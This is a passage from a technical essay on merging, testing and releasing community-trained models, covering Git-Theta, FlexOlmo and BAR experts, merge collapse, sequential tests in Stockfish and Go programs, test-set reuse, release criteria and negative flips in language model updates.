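Kandpal and colleagues tested Git-Theta on T0 3B, a language model with three billion weights. Storing a LoRA update took 0.27 GB, compared with 11.4 GB in Git LFS. Storing the removal of some unused vocabulary took about a megabyte. When training changed the whole model, however, Git-Theta still needed 10.4 to 10.6 GB, and the small saving came from compression. Git-Theta was also slower, taking over 14 minutes to add the original model, while Git LFS took under two and a half. The paper gives totals of 41.5 GB for Git-Theta and 57.0 GB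 for Git LFS, but the six Git LFS entries add up to 68.4 GB. The saving is 39% by the individual entries and 27% by the printed totals. The saving depends heavily on how many contributors send small updates.

The evidence for merging is weaker. Two branches of the model were trained on different datasets, both about whether one sentence follows from another, and averaging the branches improved the score on one dataset. Because this was a single merge of two closely related tasks, maintainers can infer little from it about combining, for example, legal and medical contributions.

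Three years later, *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, still gives Git-Theta as its example of version control for weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that people who share models often alternate between fine-tuning and merging but rarely keep a machine-readable history of their merges. Without that history, nobody can remove a contribution by subtracting it or by recomputing the merge from the remaining ones.

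### Modules that data owners train separately

A mixture-of-experts model can keep contributions separate, as SISA does, but within a single model. Some of its layers contain several parallel blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and combines the outputs of the highest-scoring ones. If two experts output 10 and 20, and the router gives them shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer outputs 13. If maintainers drop the second expert, the layer outputs 10.

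Companies normally train all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each data owner train one separately. Every owner starts from the same public model, adds a new expert next to the public one, and trains only that expert and its entry in the router, keeping everything else frozen. Because every expert is trained alongside the same public model, the experts can also work with each other without having been trained together. Maintainers assemble the full model by putting the experts side by side and stacking their router entries.

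The public model had 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Seven more experts, for subjects such as news, mathematics and code, were each trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them at a time. Its average score on 31 tasks was 52.4, up from 42.4 for the public model. That is a relative gain of about 24%, much less than the 41% in the paper's summary. The best earlier method for combining separately trained models scored 47.6.

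Keeping the data apart can lead to a lower score than training on all of it together. In a smaller comparison with four experts, the model from Shi and colleagues scored 47.8. A model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 with about twice as much computation, but 46.3 with equal computation. Joint training isn't an option for an owner who can't legally share the data.

Removal is this design's main strength. Dropping the news expert made the model worse at writing news and barely affected the other tasks. The rest of the model stayed frozen while the news expert trained, so the news data did not affect it. The only complication is that maintainers who use the optional last step, which tunes the router for all the experts together, would have to repeat it after dropping one.

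An expert can still leak some of its owner's data while it is in use. When the team gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it reproduced the continuation almost word for word for 0.7% of them. A model that had not been trained on the documents did so for 0.1%, probably because some continuations are easy to guess. The experiment also involved no separate data owners, since one team trained all the experts on datasets it held itself. It shows that the method works technically, but gives no evidence that publishers or hospitals would agree to take part.

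The FlexOlmo recipe did not work as well for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. Morrison and colleagues found that a tool-use expert trained with the shared layers frozen scored 20.3 on tool use, almost the same as without any tool training. With some of those layers unfrozen, it scored 46.4. Their method, BAR, therefore lets each expert change the shared layers, then averages the resulting versions of those layers. A model that combined experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety this way averaged 49.1, compared with 50.5 for retraining on everything together and 6.5 for ordinary averaging of separately trained models.

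BAR can upgrade one part of a model by training only the new expert and the router. Replacing the coding expert with a better one raised the coding score from 33.4 to 49.9, while no other score fell by more than half a point. A project that adds four subjects one at a time trains on four subjects' worth of data if it uses separate experts, but on 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 if it retrains on all the subjects so far each time. However, moving to a better public model would require new versions of every expert. The chat score also fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 with BAR, a drop that many users would notice.

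BAR probably also gives up FlexOlmo's clean removal, because a dropped expert's influence stays in the averaged shared layers. Maintainers could average those layers again without the departing owner's copy and retrain the router, but Morrison and colleagues did not test this. *EMO* (2026) instead trains experts jointly, and groups that can work alone emerge during training. This helps people who want to run part of a model, but not owners who need to train their parts separately.

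### Updates that pass alone and fail together

Two updates that are each acceptable alone can fail when merged. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, $y = w_1 w_2 x$. With weights of 2 and 3, it gives 6 for an input of 1. The right answer is 12, and the project accepts anything from 11 to 13. One contributor raises the first weight to 4, which gives 4 × 3 = 12. Another raises the second weight to 6, which gives 2 × 6 = 12. If the maintainers add both changes, the model gives 4 × 6 = 24. If they average the two versions, the weights are 3 and 4.5, and the model gives 13.5. Both results are outside the accepted range. Real networks also pass the output of one layer to the next, so changes in different layers can compound in the same way.

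Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a severe case when merging two specialist versions of the language model Qwen2.5. On a test of school mathematics problems, the mathematics specialist scored 84.4 and the coding specialist 81.8, but the merged model scored 22.0. Each specialist would have struggled to pass a broad test on its own, because both averaged less than the base model across six tests. The team also trained a Japanese specialist and a medical one from a smaller base. Further training at a higher learning rate (a larger step size) made each better at predicting text in its own field, but merging them at that point produced a model that averaged 35.8 across the six tests, compared with 56.1 for the base.

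The same paper offers a check that maintainers can run before merging. It measures how far the contributors disagree about each weight, using the variance of their changes. Ana and Ben changed the first weight by +0.3 and −0.1, so the mean change is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04. The warning score is

$$c\sqrt{\bar{I}/K}$$

where $\bar{I}$ is the average variance, $K$ is the number of contributions, and $c$ is the strength at which maintainers apply the average change. Computing the variances takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with seven billion weights.

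Across 22 merges, the score flagged five of the seven that collapsed and none of the 15 harmless ones. The team also made 14 predictions before testing, and 12 were right. Both misses were merges that the score had not flagged but that fell about 30 points below the base. One of them combined a coding model with its own instruction-following version, a pair many maintainers would have assumed to be compatible. The check takes little enough compute to run every time, but a good score does not replace the real tests. It also does not measure whether the merged model is safe to use.

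Lee and colleagues can repair most of the collapses. In the mathematics and coding case, their method shrinks the combined change to about 2% of its original size, which brings the six-test average back to 67.8, against 68.0 for the base. The repaired model codes slightly better than the base but loses much of the mathematics contributor's improvement, scoring 30.2 on a harder mathematics test, compared with the specialist's 53.6.

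### Testing each merge or testing batches

Testing ten contributions separately takes ten tests, testing every pair takes 45, and testing every possible combination takes 1,023. To run fewer tests, maintainers can test each contribution against the current release, which includes everything accepted so far, and merge it before testing the next. This catches clashes with earlier contributions, but it is slow because the tests can't run at the same time.

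*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) measures such clashes as the change in the score on one contributor's task when a second contribution is merged in. When Morrison and colleagues added the tool-use expert, for example, the mathematics score fell from 58.5 to 56.5, an interference of −2.0. Losses this small can pass each time and still add up over a dozen contributions, so maintainers should also occasionally compare the model with an older release.

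Testing contributions only one at a time can also lead a project to reject useful work. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested four base models and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. Only 25% of the individual versions beat their base on average across 16 tests. When they merged versions by adding their differences from the base, 49% of the pairs beat the base, as did 88% of the groups of four and every group of six or more. Similarly, all seven FlexOlmo specialists averaged less than the public model when run alone, but together they improved it by ten points.

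This supports using batches, though the gains in the study by Hitit and colleagues were small, at about one point for all 12 versions together. "Every group" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the larger groups were drawn from the same 12 models and overlapped heavily. A batch that passes may also contain an update that contributes nothing or does slight harm.

When a batch of eight fails, maintainers can test half of it, then half of the failing half, and find a single bad contribution in three more tests. This works only if one contribution causes the failure. In the example with two weights, each half passes alone, so maintainers would have to start testing pairs, of which a batch of eight has 28. A batch can also pass even though some of its contributions would fail without the others. Lee and colleagues found that the mathematics and coding specialists collapsed when merged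 as a pair but merged harmlessly with a third model, probably because their method scales every change down to the size of the smallest, and the third model differed little from the base. A successful batch is therefore evidence about that exact combination, and maintainers need to test again if they remove anything.

Stockfish mostly tests changes one at a time. Under its guide, each test should cover one idea, and contributors should start from the current version of the program, according to the *Fishtest faq*. The one exception is a "union", in which a contributor combines two changes that narrowly failed the sequential test (which plays games until the evidence favours one side) and tests them together. A union may contain at most two changes, and each must be trivial, such as a new value for a constant. A change that adds or removes an idea must pass on its own.

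The limit makes sense because every retest is another chance to pass by luck. Ten near-misses make 45 pairs, but 1,013 combinations of two or more. If all the combinations were worthless and 5% passed by chance, testing every pair would let through about two, and testing every combination would let through about 50. The FAQ gives a similar reason for limiting contributors to four or five attempts at a single idea.

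## Testing whether an update is an improvement

A candidate that is no better than the current release can still outscore it by chance. If two equally strong Go programs play 400 games, the newer one has about a one-in-six chance of winning at least 210. The typical error in a win rate over $n$ games is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 2.5 percentage points for 400 games. Testers need four times as many games to halve that error.

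The result can also depend on when the testers stop. Leela Zero, a Go program that volunteers trained together, accepted a new network if it won about 55% of a 400-game match against the current one. In August 2019, a server error let one match continue past 400 games. The forum thread *LZ's progression* reproduces the match records, which show the new network passing with 55.08% after 708 games and failing with 53.95% after 923.

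Honest testers have the same problem if they check a match repeatedly and stop once the difference looks significant. Someone who checks ten times at equal intervals, using the usual two-sided 5% test each time, will find a significant difference between two equally strong programs about 19% of the time.

### The sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets testers check after every game, because its error rates already allow for the checking. The tester first chooses two hypotheses. Suppose that games can't end in a draw, that H0 is "the candidate wins 50% of its games" and that H1 is "the candidate wins 55%". A win is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as probable under H1 as under H0, and a loss is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as probable. Multiplying these ratios for all the games gives the likelihood ratio. Adding their logarithms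 is easier, and gives the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR. For $W$ wins and $L$ losses,

$$\text{LLR} = W\ln 1.1 + L\ln 0.9 \approx 0.0953\,W - 0.1054\,L$$

Thirty wins and 20 losses give an LLR of 0.75. That record is $e^{0.75} \approx 2.1$ times as probable under H1 as under H0, which is weak evidence, so the match continues.

The tester accepts the candidate when the likelihood ratio rises to an upper limit $A$ and rejects it when the ratio falls to a lower limit $B$. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of accepting a candidate when H0 is true, and $\beta$ the chance of rejecting one when H1 is true. Every sequence of games that ends in acceptance is at least $A$ times as probable under H1 as under H0. Adding up all those sequences gives $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$. The sequences that end in rejection give $\beta \le B(1-\alpha)$ in the same way. Wald's test treats both as equalities:

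$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates at 5%, $A$ is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and $B$ is 1/19, so the LLR has to reach $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ or $-2.94$. The argument holds for a match of any length, so testers can check the LLR as often as they like.

The two error rates don't have to be equal. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, gives an example with bounds of −2.25 and 2.89, which correspond to 5% false passes and 10% false failures. The guide also warns that the test shows only which hypothesis the results favour, not the size of the gain.

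### How Stockfish tested a network

Once a contributor has uploaded a network, Stockfish's testing site, Fishtest, distributes test games to volunteers' computers. The network first plays fast games, in which each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it plays slower games, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Under Stockfish's guide, contributors should never stop a standard test themselves unless they find a critical bug very early. Fishtest also runs a statistical check for machines that return odd results.

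The programs play games in pairs, swapping colours between them. If an opening strongly favours White, both programs may win with White, and the pair gives no evidence about which is stronger. Counting those games separately would treat the effect of the opening as random noise. Fishtest instead scores each pair as a unit, with five possible outcomes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025) gives these results for a network that Stockfish adopted on 30 November 2025:

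| New network's points from a pair | Pairs in the short test | Pairs in the long test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 435 | 38 |
| ½ | 15,348 | 5,370 |
| 1 | 33,384 | 14,408 |
| 1½ | 15,710 | 5,720 |
| 2 | 483 | 36 |

According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the five-outcome model substantially reduces the number of games needed. For this network, the variance per game in the short test is 0.066 when calculated from pairs and 0.129 from single games, so scoring by pairs roughly halved the number of games needed. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Michel reported that the correlation between paired games was "real and quite strong", but left open whether it came from the openings or from the close similarity of the programs. Either way, Stockfish's developers found that unbalanced openings distinguish programs better than balanced ones.

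The network won 34,028 of its 130,720 short games, lost 33,570 and drew 63,122. Counting a draw as half a point, its score was

$$s = \frac{34{,}028 + 63{,}122/2}{130{,}720} = 0.50175$$

Chess players convert such a score, $s$, into a difference in Elo, the usual rating scale, with $400\log_{10}\big(s/(1-s)\big)$. This gives a gain of 1.2 Elo. Of the 51,144 long games, the network won 13,140, lost 12,794 and drew 25,210, which is a gain of 2.4 Elo. The 95% margins of error are about ±1.0 and ±1.4, so the difference between the two gains may be due to chance.

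### Why a gain of 1.2 passed a test set at 0 and 2

The short test compared a gain of 0 with a gain of 2, and the long test compared 0.5 with 2.5. A gain of 1.2 looks too small to clear the first test so decisively, but Fishtest states its bounds in normalized Elo, which divides the gain by the variability of the results:

$$\text{normalized Elo} = 347.4 \times \frac{s - 0.5}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation per game, calculated from the pairs. The constant makes the two scales agree when $\sigma$ is 0.5, as it is for evenly matched players who never draw. Frequent draws and paired openings make $\sigma$ smaller. It was 0.258 in the short test and 0.236 in the long one, so the network gained about 2.4 and 5.0 normalized Elo. The two scales can differ widely. *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025) quotes a match against an older Stockfish that came to 42.24 Elo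 and 102.67 normalized Elo.

Normalized Elo makes the expected length of a test depend only on its bounds, whatever the draw rate or the choice of openings. It also simplifies the LLR. For $N$ games, hypotheses $e_0$ and $e_1$, and a measured gain $\hat e$, a good approximation is

$$\text{LLR} \approx \frac{N\,(e_1 - e_0)}{347.4^2}\left(\hat e - \frac{e_0 + e_1}{2}\right)$$

The short test gives 130,720 × 2 × (2.36 − 1) / 347.4² ≈ 2.95, and the long test gives 51,144 × 2 × (4.98 − 1.5) / 347.4² ≈ 2.95. Fishtest reported 2.95 for both, just over the bound.

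A fixed-length test with the short test's hypotheses and error rates would need about 327,000 games. The sequential test averages about 160,000 if either hypothesis is exactly true, and about 260,000 if the true value is halfway between them. Individual tests vary widely. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0515* (2026) records a change that passed only after 677,344 short games, with a gain of about 0.6 Elo. By Stockfish's figures, one processor core takes about half a minute per short game and three minutes per long game. At that rate, even the November network's two tests would take one core around 150 days.

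Projects that expect larger gains can use much shorter tests. Widening the gap between the hypotheses from 2 to 10 cuts the average test length to one twenty-fifth, and the guide for chess programmers suggests hypotheses of 0 and 10 for weaker programs.

The same approach can show whether a change does harm. Stockfish tests simplifications, which remove code, with lower bounds, such as −1.75 and 0.25 in one example from its guide. The chance that a change with true gain $e$ passes is approximately

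$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 19^{-(2e - e_0 - e_1)/(e_1 - e_0)}}$$

A change with no effect passes about 90% of the time with those bounds, compared with 5% in the short test for new features.

A test result applies only to the exact versions that played. The November network played against another new network, and Stockfish adopted both on the same day. Next Chess Move shows that the other network had passed its own tests. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) records that Stockfish reversed an accepted change in May 2026 because the two tests cited in its support were for different code.

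The measured gains of accepted changes also tend to be too high, because a change is more likely to pass if luck improved its test results. The Stockfish project therefore measures overall progress in separate matches against a fixed older release, and this progress is typically smaller than the sum of the gains measured for each change. Small improvements still add up. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo stronger than Stockfish 18.

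### Simpler rules from Go

Leela Zero's 55% rule came from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current network to replace it in generating training games. A new network equal in strength to the current one would pass about 2% of the time. But one with a true win rate of 52%, a gain of 14 Elo, would pass only about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of 55% would pass about half the time.

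The rule also gives a definite pass or fail when two networks are nearly tied. In August 2019, Leela Zero's network 239 failed against network 230 with 212 wins in 400 games, and network 240 passed against it with 225 wins in 401. A sequential test comparing win rates of 50% and 55% would have continued at both totals, where the log-likelihood ratios are 0.40 and 2.90. Network 240 won 58.25% of the games in a separate 400-game match.

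Other promotions were due more to luck. A 55% win rate corresponds to 35 Elo, but according to a result posted in the same thread, the true gain was about 5 Elo per network over a long series. Vargo calculated in *LZ's progression* that ten successive promotions at 55% should give the last network odds of $(55/45)^{10} \approx 7.4$ to 1 against the first, or an 88% win rate. But in a 50-game test, network 212 beat network 202 only 64% of the time.

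Other players objected that strength in Go has several dimensions, so win rates need not multiply like this. One player can beat a second, who beats a third, who beats the first. That could explain part of the gap, but luck in the original matches is the simpler explanation, since a network had to score at least 55% to be promoted. Fifty games are too few to show how much each contributed. They are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 51% to 77%, but make 88% very unlikely.

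Some projects loosened or dropped the requirement that a new network beat its predecessor in a match. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, skipped the match and updated a single network continually (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (2018), a discussion among contributors to the chess project Leela Chess Zero, describes a gate that admitted networks up to 50 Elo weaker than their predecessor. To save time, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, required a new network for the Go program KataGo to win only 100 of 200 games. A network equal to its predecessor passes that gate slightly more than half the time, and one with a true win rate of 45% passes about 9% of the time.

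These gates chose a network to generate training games, where a slightly weak choice does limited damage before it is replaced. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) uses this reasoning to defend a gate that stops testing once a 95% confidence interval for the win rate excludes 50%. Because the interval is checked repeatedly, the gate doesn't provide exactly 95% confidence, but according to the paper it is precise enough for this purpose. A project that releases the winning model to users has less room for error.

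KataGo now rates all its networks together instead of holding a match for each replacement. Its public training run has 958 networks, and volunteers have contributed about 2.14 million games to rate them. To choose the "strongest confidently-rated" network, KataGo excludes any whose rating has a standard deviation of 100 Elo or more, subtracts two standard deviations from each remaining rating, and picks the network with the highest result. If network A has a rating of 14,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and network B has a rating of 14,030 with a standard deviation of 40, their scores are 13,980 and 13,950, so KataGo picks A.

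This penalty reduces the advantage of a lucky start but doesn't remove it. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, one user noticed that the chosen network's rating had dropped from above 13,250 to 13,226.9 after roughly 1,300 more games, and asked whether the rule needed changing. lightvector replied for the project that the aim was to find a reliably good network, and that this one was still among the strongest. This is a reasonable defence if users need a safe default, but the rule sets no fixed limit on how often a new choice will be worse than the old one.

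KataGo's ratings also favour large, slow networks, because both networks in a game get the same number of search steps. The project estimates that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 Elo, enough to reverse many rankings on a user's own computer. Stockfish's test games run on a clock, so their results take a network's speed into account.

### Classifiers and language models

For models that label images or answer questions, testers can get much of the benefit of paired games by giving both versions the same items. The difference in accuracy then depends only on the candidate's fixes (items that only it gets right) and its negative flips (items that only the current version gets right).

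In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the candidate fixes 50 and breaks 30. If neither version were better, each of the 80 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. A fair coin tossed 80 times lands heads 50 or more times about 1.7% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the candidate had fixed 95 and broken 75, the net gain would still be 20 scans, but luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 7% of the time.

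Testers can use the expected share of changed items to decide how large a test set they need. If a fraction $p$ of items changes and the true gain is $\delta$, the approximate number of items is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, p}{\delta^2}$$

The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ come from the normal distribution. For a one-sided 5% error rate, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. If 10% of items change and the true gain is one percentage point,

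$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.10}{0.01^2} \approx 6{,}200$$

If testers gave the two versions different items, they would need about 19,400 items for each version to detect a rise from 80% to 81%. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items, whether the versions get the same items or different ones.

A sequential test works here too. With 10% of items changing, a one-point gain means 5.5% of items are fixes and 4.5% are breaks, so 55% of the changes are fixes. The tester can use the LLR formula from the Go example, counting fixes as wins and breaks as losses. With the same error rates as before, the test needs about 3,800 items on average if the gain is real and 2,700 if the candidate is no better. A run can take many more, so a project with a fixed test set may run out of items before reaching an answer.

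These figures assume that test items are independent. Questions about the same passage tend to succeed or fail together, so testers should count each passage as one observation, much as Fishtest does with each pair of games. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so some changes in the results may be unrelated to the update.

### Forty worthless updates

If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a worthless update, a project that tests 40 such updates will accept two on average and has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. If the project also tests ten real improvements with 80% power, it will accept about eight of them. About one in five of its accepted updates will then be worthless, even though every test worked as designed.

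The project can lower the false acceptance rate allowed for each test. Dividing 5% by 40 tests gives 0.125% per test, which keeps the chance of any false acceptance below 5%. But the number of items needed to detect a one-point gain then rises from 6,200 to about 15,000, and every candidate has to meet the stricter standard.

Retesting only the updates that passed, using fresh items, usually takes less testing. On average, two of the 40 worthless updates pass the first round and 0.1 pass the second. About six of the ten real improvements pass both. Stockfish's short and long tests also provide this second check, in addition to measuring performance at two speeds. A network with no effect at either speed has a 5% chance of passing the short test and a 1.2% chance of passing the long one, so its chance of passing both is about 1 in 1,700.

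Stockfish needs a very low false-positive rate because it tests so many changes. The project tested nearly 13,000 changes for Stockfish 15, released in 2022, and kept the best 200. If all 13,000 had been worthless, a single test at 5% would have let through about 650, and the current pair of tests about eight.

### Reusing a test set

The calculations for repeated testing assume fresh items each time. When a project uses the same test set for every candidate, gains that came from luck stay in the baseline. Suppose each update changes 100 answers at random on a 1,000-item test without improving the model. The score typically moves up or down by about one point. If the maintainers accept any update that raises it, the average accepted update appears to add 0.8 points. After five acceptances, the reported score could be as much as four points higher than the model would achieve on new items.

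When maintainers repeatedly choose updates by their scores on the same test items, they gradually fit the model to those items, even if nobody trains on them. This can harm later contributors, whose better updates have to beat a release whose score was raised by luck over several rounds.

Stockfish has a mild form of the problem because its test games start from a fixed collection of openings. Changes that happen to suit those openings are more likely to pass, and the project warns that their gains may shrink when the program plays from other openings.

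The most reliable remedy is to replace the test items, or at least to keep a second set that nobody uses until a release is nearly ready. If new items are expensive, whoever holds the test set can limit the number of attempts and report only "pass" or "fail". Exact scores reveal far more about the items, and contributors can use even small changes in score to guide their next attempt.

Hiding the scores lets maintainers reuse one test set for several rounds, which takes fewer items than using a fresh set each time. If each contribution can depend only on earlier pass-or-fail results, ten rounds allow at most $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$ candidates. Dividing a 5% error rate among all of them keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%, however contributors respond to the results. For a one-point gain with 10% of items changing, this takes about 22,000 items, while ten fresh test sets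 with the same overall protection would take about 117,000 in total. The calculation no longer holds if someone leaks the items or the exact scores.

### What chess has and most models lack

Chess programs have an agreed measure of success because the rules decide who won. They also have an almost unlimited supply of new tests. Stockfish's volunteers ran roughly a billion test games in the year before Stockfish 15, and nobody had to label the results.

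Even in chess, whether an update is an improvement can depend on the time limit. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) describes a network that runs slightly slower than its predecessor but judges positions better, which outweighs the lost speed in very long games. Stockfish's developers can test at a few chosen time limits, but a language model's users may want accurate translation, working code or safe medical advice, and no match result combines these into one number. Programming tasks come closest to chess because software can run the code and check the answer, although people still have to choose which tasks count.

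Fresh test data is hardest to get for medical models. The five hospitals in the collapsed-lung example need at least 5,000 training images between them, and two radiologists have to read each one. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 6,200 test images, which is more than the training minimum. If one X-ray in ten shows a collapsed lung, detecting a one-point gain on those patients alone would take about 62,000 test images. With a more realistic test set of 1,000 images, the smallest overall gain the hospitals could detect with 80% power is about 2.5 points.

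## Setting the criteria for release

Before testing begins, maintainers need to write down how large a gain justifies an update and which losses would rule it out, because a test result doesn't settle whether to release a candidate.

### What a release rule contains

The first criterion is usually a required gain, specified by the test set, the measure, the minimum improvement and the certainty needed. For example, "at least one percentage point more correct answers on test set B, with a 95% lower limit above zero" can be tested, while "better at medical questions" is too vague. The minimum matters because a very large test set can confirm a gain of only 0.1 points, which few users would think worth switching for.

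A floor sets the largest loss the project will tolerate on a particular task or for a particular group. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, an international forum of medical-device regulators, recommends a similar check that updated software should still meet the requirements the change was not meant to affect. It also recommends criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful.

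A minimum score set relative to the current release can allow small losses to add up over many releases, so the criteria also need either an absolute minimum score or a comparison with a fixed older release.

Safety conditions are requirements that no gain elsewhere can offset. A medical model might have to detect every case of an immediately dangerous condition in a special test set, and a language model might have to withhold instructions for making a weapon. Even if a model passes all $n$ trials of such a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A model that passes 300 trials may fail one time in a hundred, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

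The rule also needs a limit on computing requirements, such as memory or seconds per answer, because a more accurate model is no use to a clinic whose computer can't run it. Documentation is simpler to check, since maintainers can require a record of the data versions, training recipe, licence, test results and known weaknesses, and withhold the release until that record is complete.

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar controls for companies that keep updating language models: comparable tests across versions, release decisions based on the risk of regression, and a log of who approved what. Its survey of more than 20 industrial models found that developers rarely turn such practices into a reusable process.

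Even a well-designed rule covers only what the tests measure. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that a hospital model can stop helping patients even while its technical scores hold steady, for example because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. Passing the release criteria is a reason to use a model, but hospitals still have to check whether patients benefit.

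### Fixed floors and weighted totals

Instead of setting floors, maintainers could give each task an importance $v_i$, multiply it by the change in that task's score $\Delta_i$, and accept any candidate with a high enough total:

$$S = \sum_i v_i \Delta_i$$

Suppose a language model's maintainers give English 60% of the total, coding 30% and Swahili 10%. A candidate gains three points in English and one in coding, but loses 12 in Swahili. Its total is

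$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-12) = +0.9$$

The total supports release, although Swahili speakers would get a much worse model. A floor of −2 on Swahili would block the release. Raising Swahili's share to 17% and shrinking the other two shares in proportion would also block it, but few people could justify choosing 17% over 10% except by pointing to the result they wanted.

Weighted totals do avoid the sudden cut-off that a floor creates. With a floor of −2, a loss of 1.9 points passes and a loss of 2.1 fails, however large the gains elsewhere. Having many floors also makes it more likely that a harmless candidate will be rejected. If a project has 20 independent floors, and a harmless candidate has a 10% chance of failing each through bad luck, the candidate passes them all only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time.

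Minimum scores and a weighted total work best together. Maintainers can set minimums for the few tasks and groups where some users could not accept a serious drop in performance, and use the weighted total to settle trade-offs among the rest. They still have to decide in advance how much each task matters, and publish those decisions so that contributors know what they are working towards.

### Counting negative flips

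Floors protect tasks and groups, but users can also suffer from changes scattered across many individual cases. Suppose the current release gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the candidate gets 820, fixing 70 cases and breaking 50. The 50 broken cases are negative flips. The negative flip rate is 50/1,000 = 5% of all cases, or 50/800 = 6.25% of the cases that the current release got right.

Both definitions are in use, so a limit of "no more than 6% negative flips" is ambiguous, and this candidate would pass under only one of them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases that the old version got right. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), a study of the search tools that find passages for language models to read, does the same. The results in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*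 (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, are consistent with dividing by all cases.

With 800 cases right before the update and 820 after, the number of negative flips could be anywhere from 0 to 180. A useful benchmark is the number to expect if the candidate's errors were unrelated to the current release's. The candidate gets 180 cases wrong, and the current release would have got 80% of those, or 144, right. The actual 50 flips are 35% of that number. Ricci and colleagues report a relative rate that appears to be calculated this way. It was 43.3% for an ordinary update on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

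Some flips result from lucky guesses. Suppose the old and new versions both guess, independently and at random, on 100 questions with four options each. The old version gets about 25 right, and the new version gets about 19 of those 25 wrong. Maintainers can estimate this background rate by retraining the current release from a different random starting point and counting the flips between the two copies. A limit below that rate would block nearly every retrained candidate.

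### Predicting and reducing flips

Sheng and Lu measured flips in real updates to four families of open language models: Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Their main comparison covers five updates and six tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The share of formerly correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest figure came from a Mistral update on a hard mathematics test. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the new version got 248 of the old version's 449 correct answers wrong. The old version was weak at this test, so some of the 449 may have been lucky. The same pattern appeared in a Qwen update whose old version was stronger on the test used. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose by 8.2 points, but it lost 274 of 999 correct answers.

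Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether a signal available while the model is answering could identify likely flips. One candidate was the new version's confidence in its own answer. Another was likelihood drift, the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the two versions assign to the same text. If the new version assigns its answer −0.2 and the old version assigns that answer −0.9, the drift is 0.7. They checked whether each of the other signals improved on predictions made from confidence alone. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so guessing would score 0.5.

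No signal worked best in every case. On the broad knowledge test, the new version's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On the hard mathematics test, adding likelihood drift raised the score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and made almost no difference for the other two. It also helped more often than not on the two programming tests, but one of them had only 10 to 17 flips per update, too few to be sure.

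These scores also depend on knowing which of the old answers were right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on the broad knowledge test fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. One of three trials showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points, but they had chosen the signals after seeing the results. The models were fairly small, with seven to nine billion weights, and ran without a separate reasoning phase, so flip rates in today's largest models may differ.

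For release decisions, the signals can't replace running both versions on cases with known answers, but they could help maintainers choose which unlabelled cases a person should check first.

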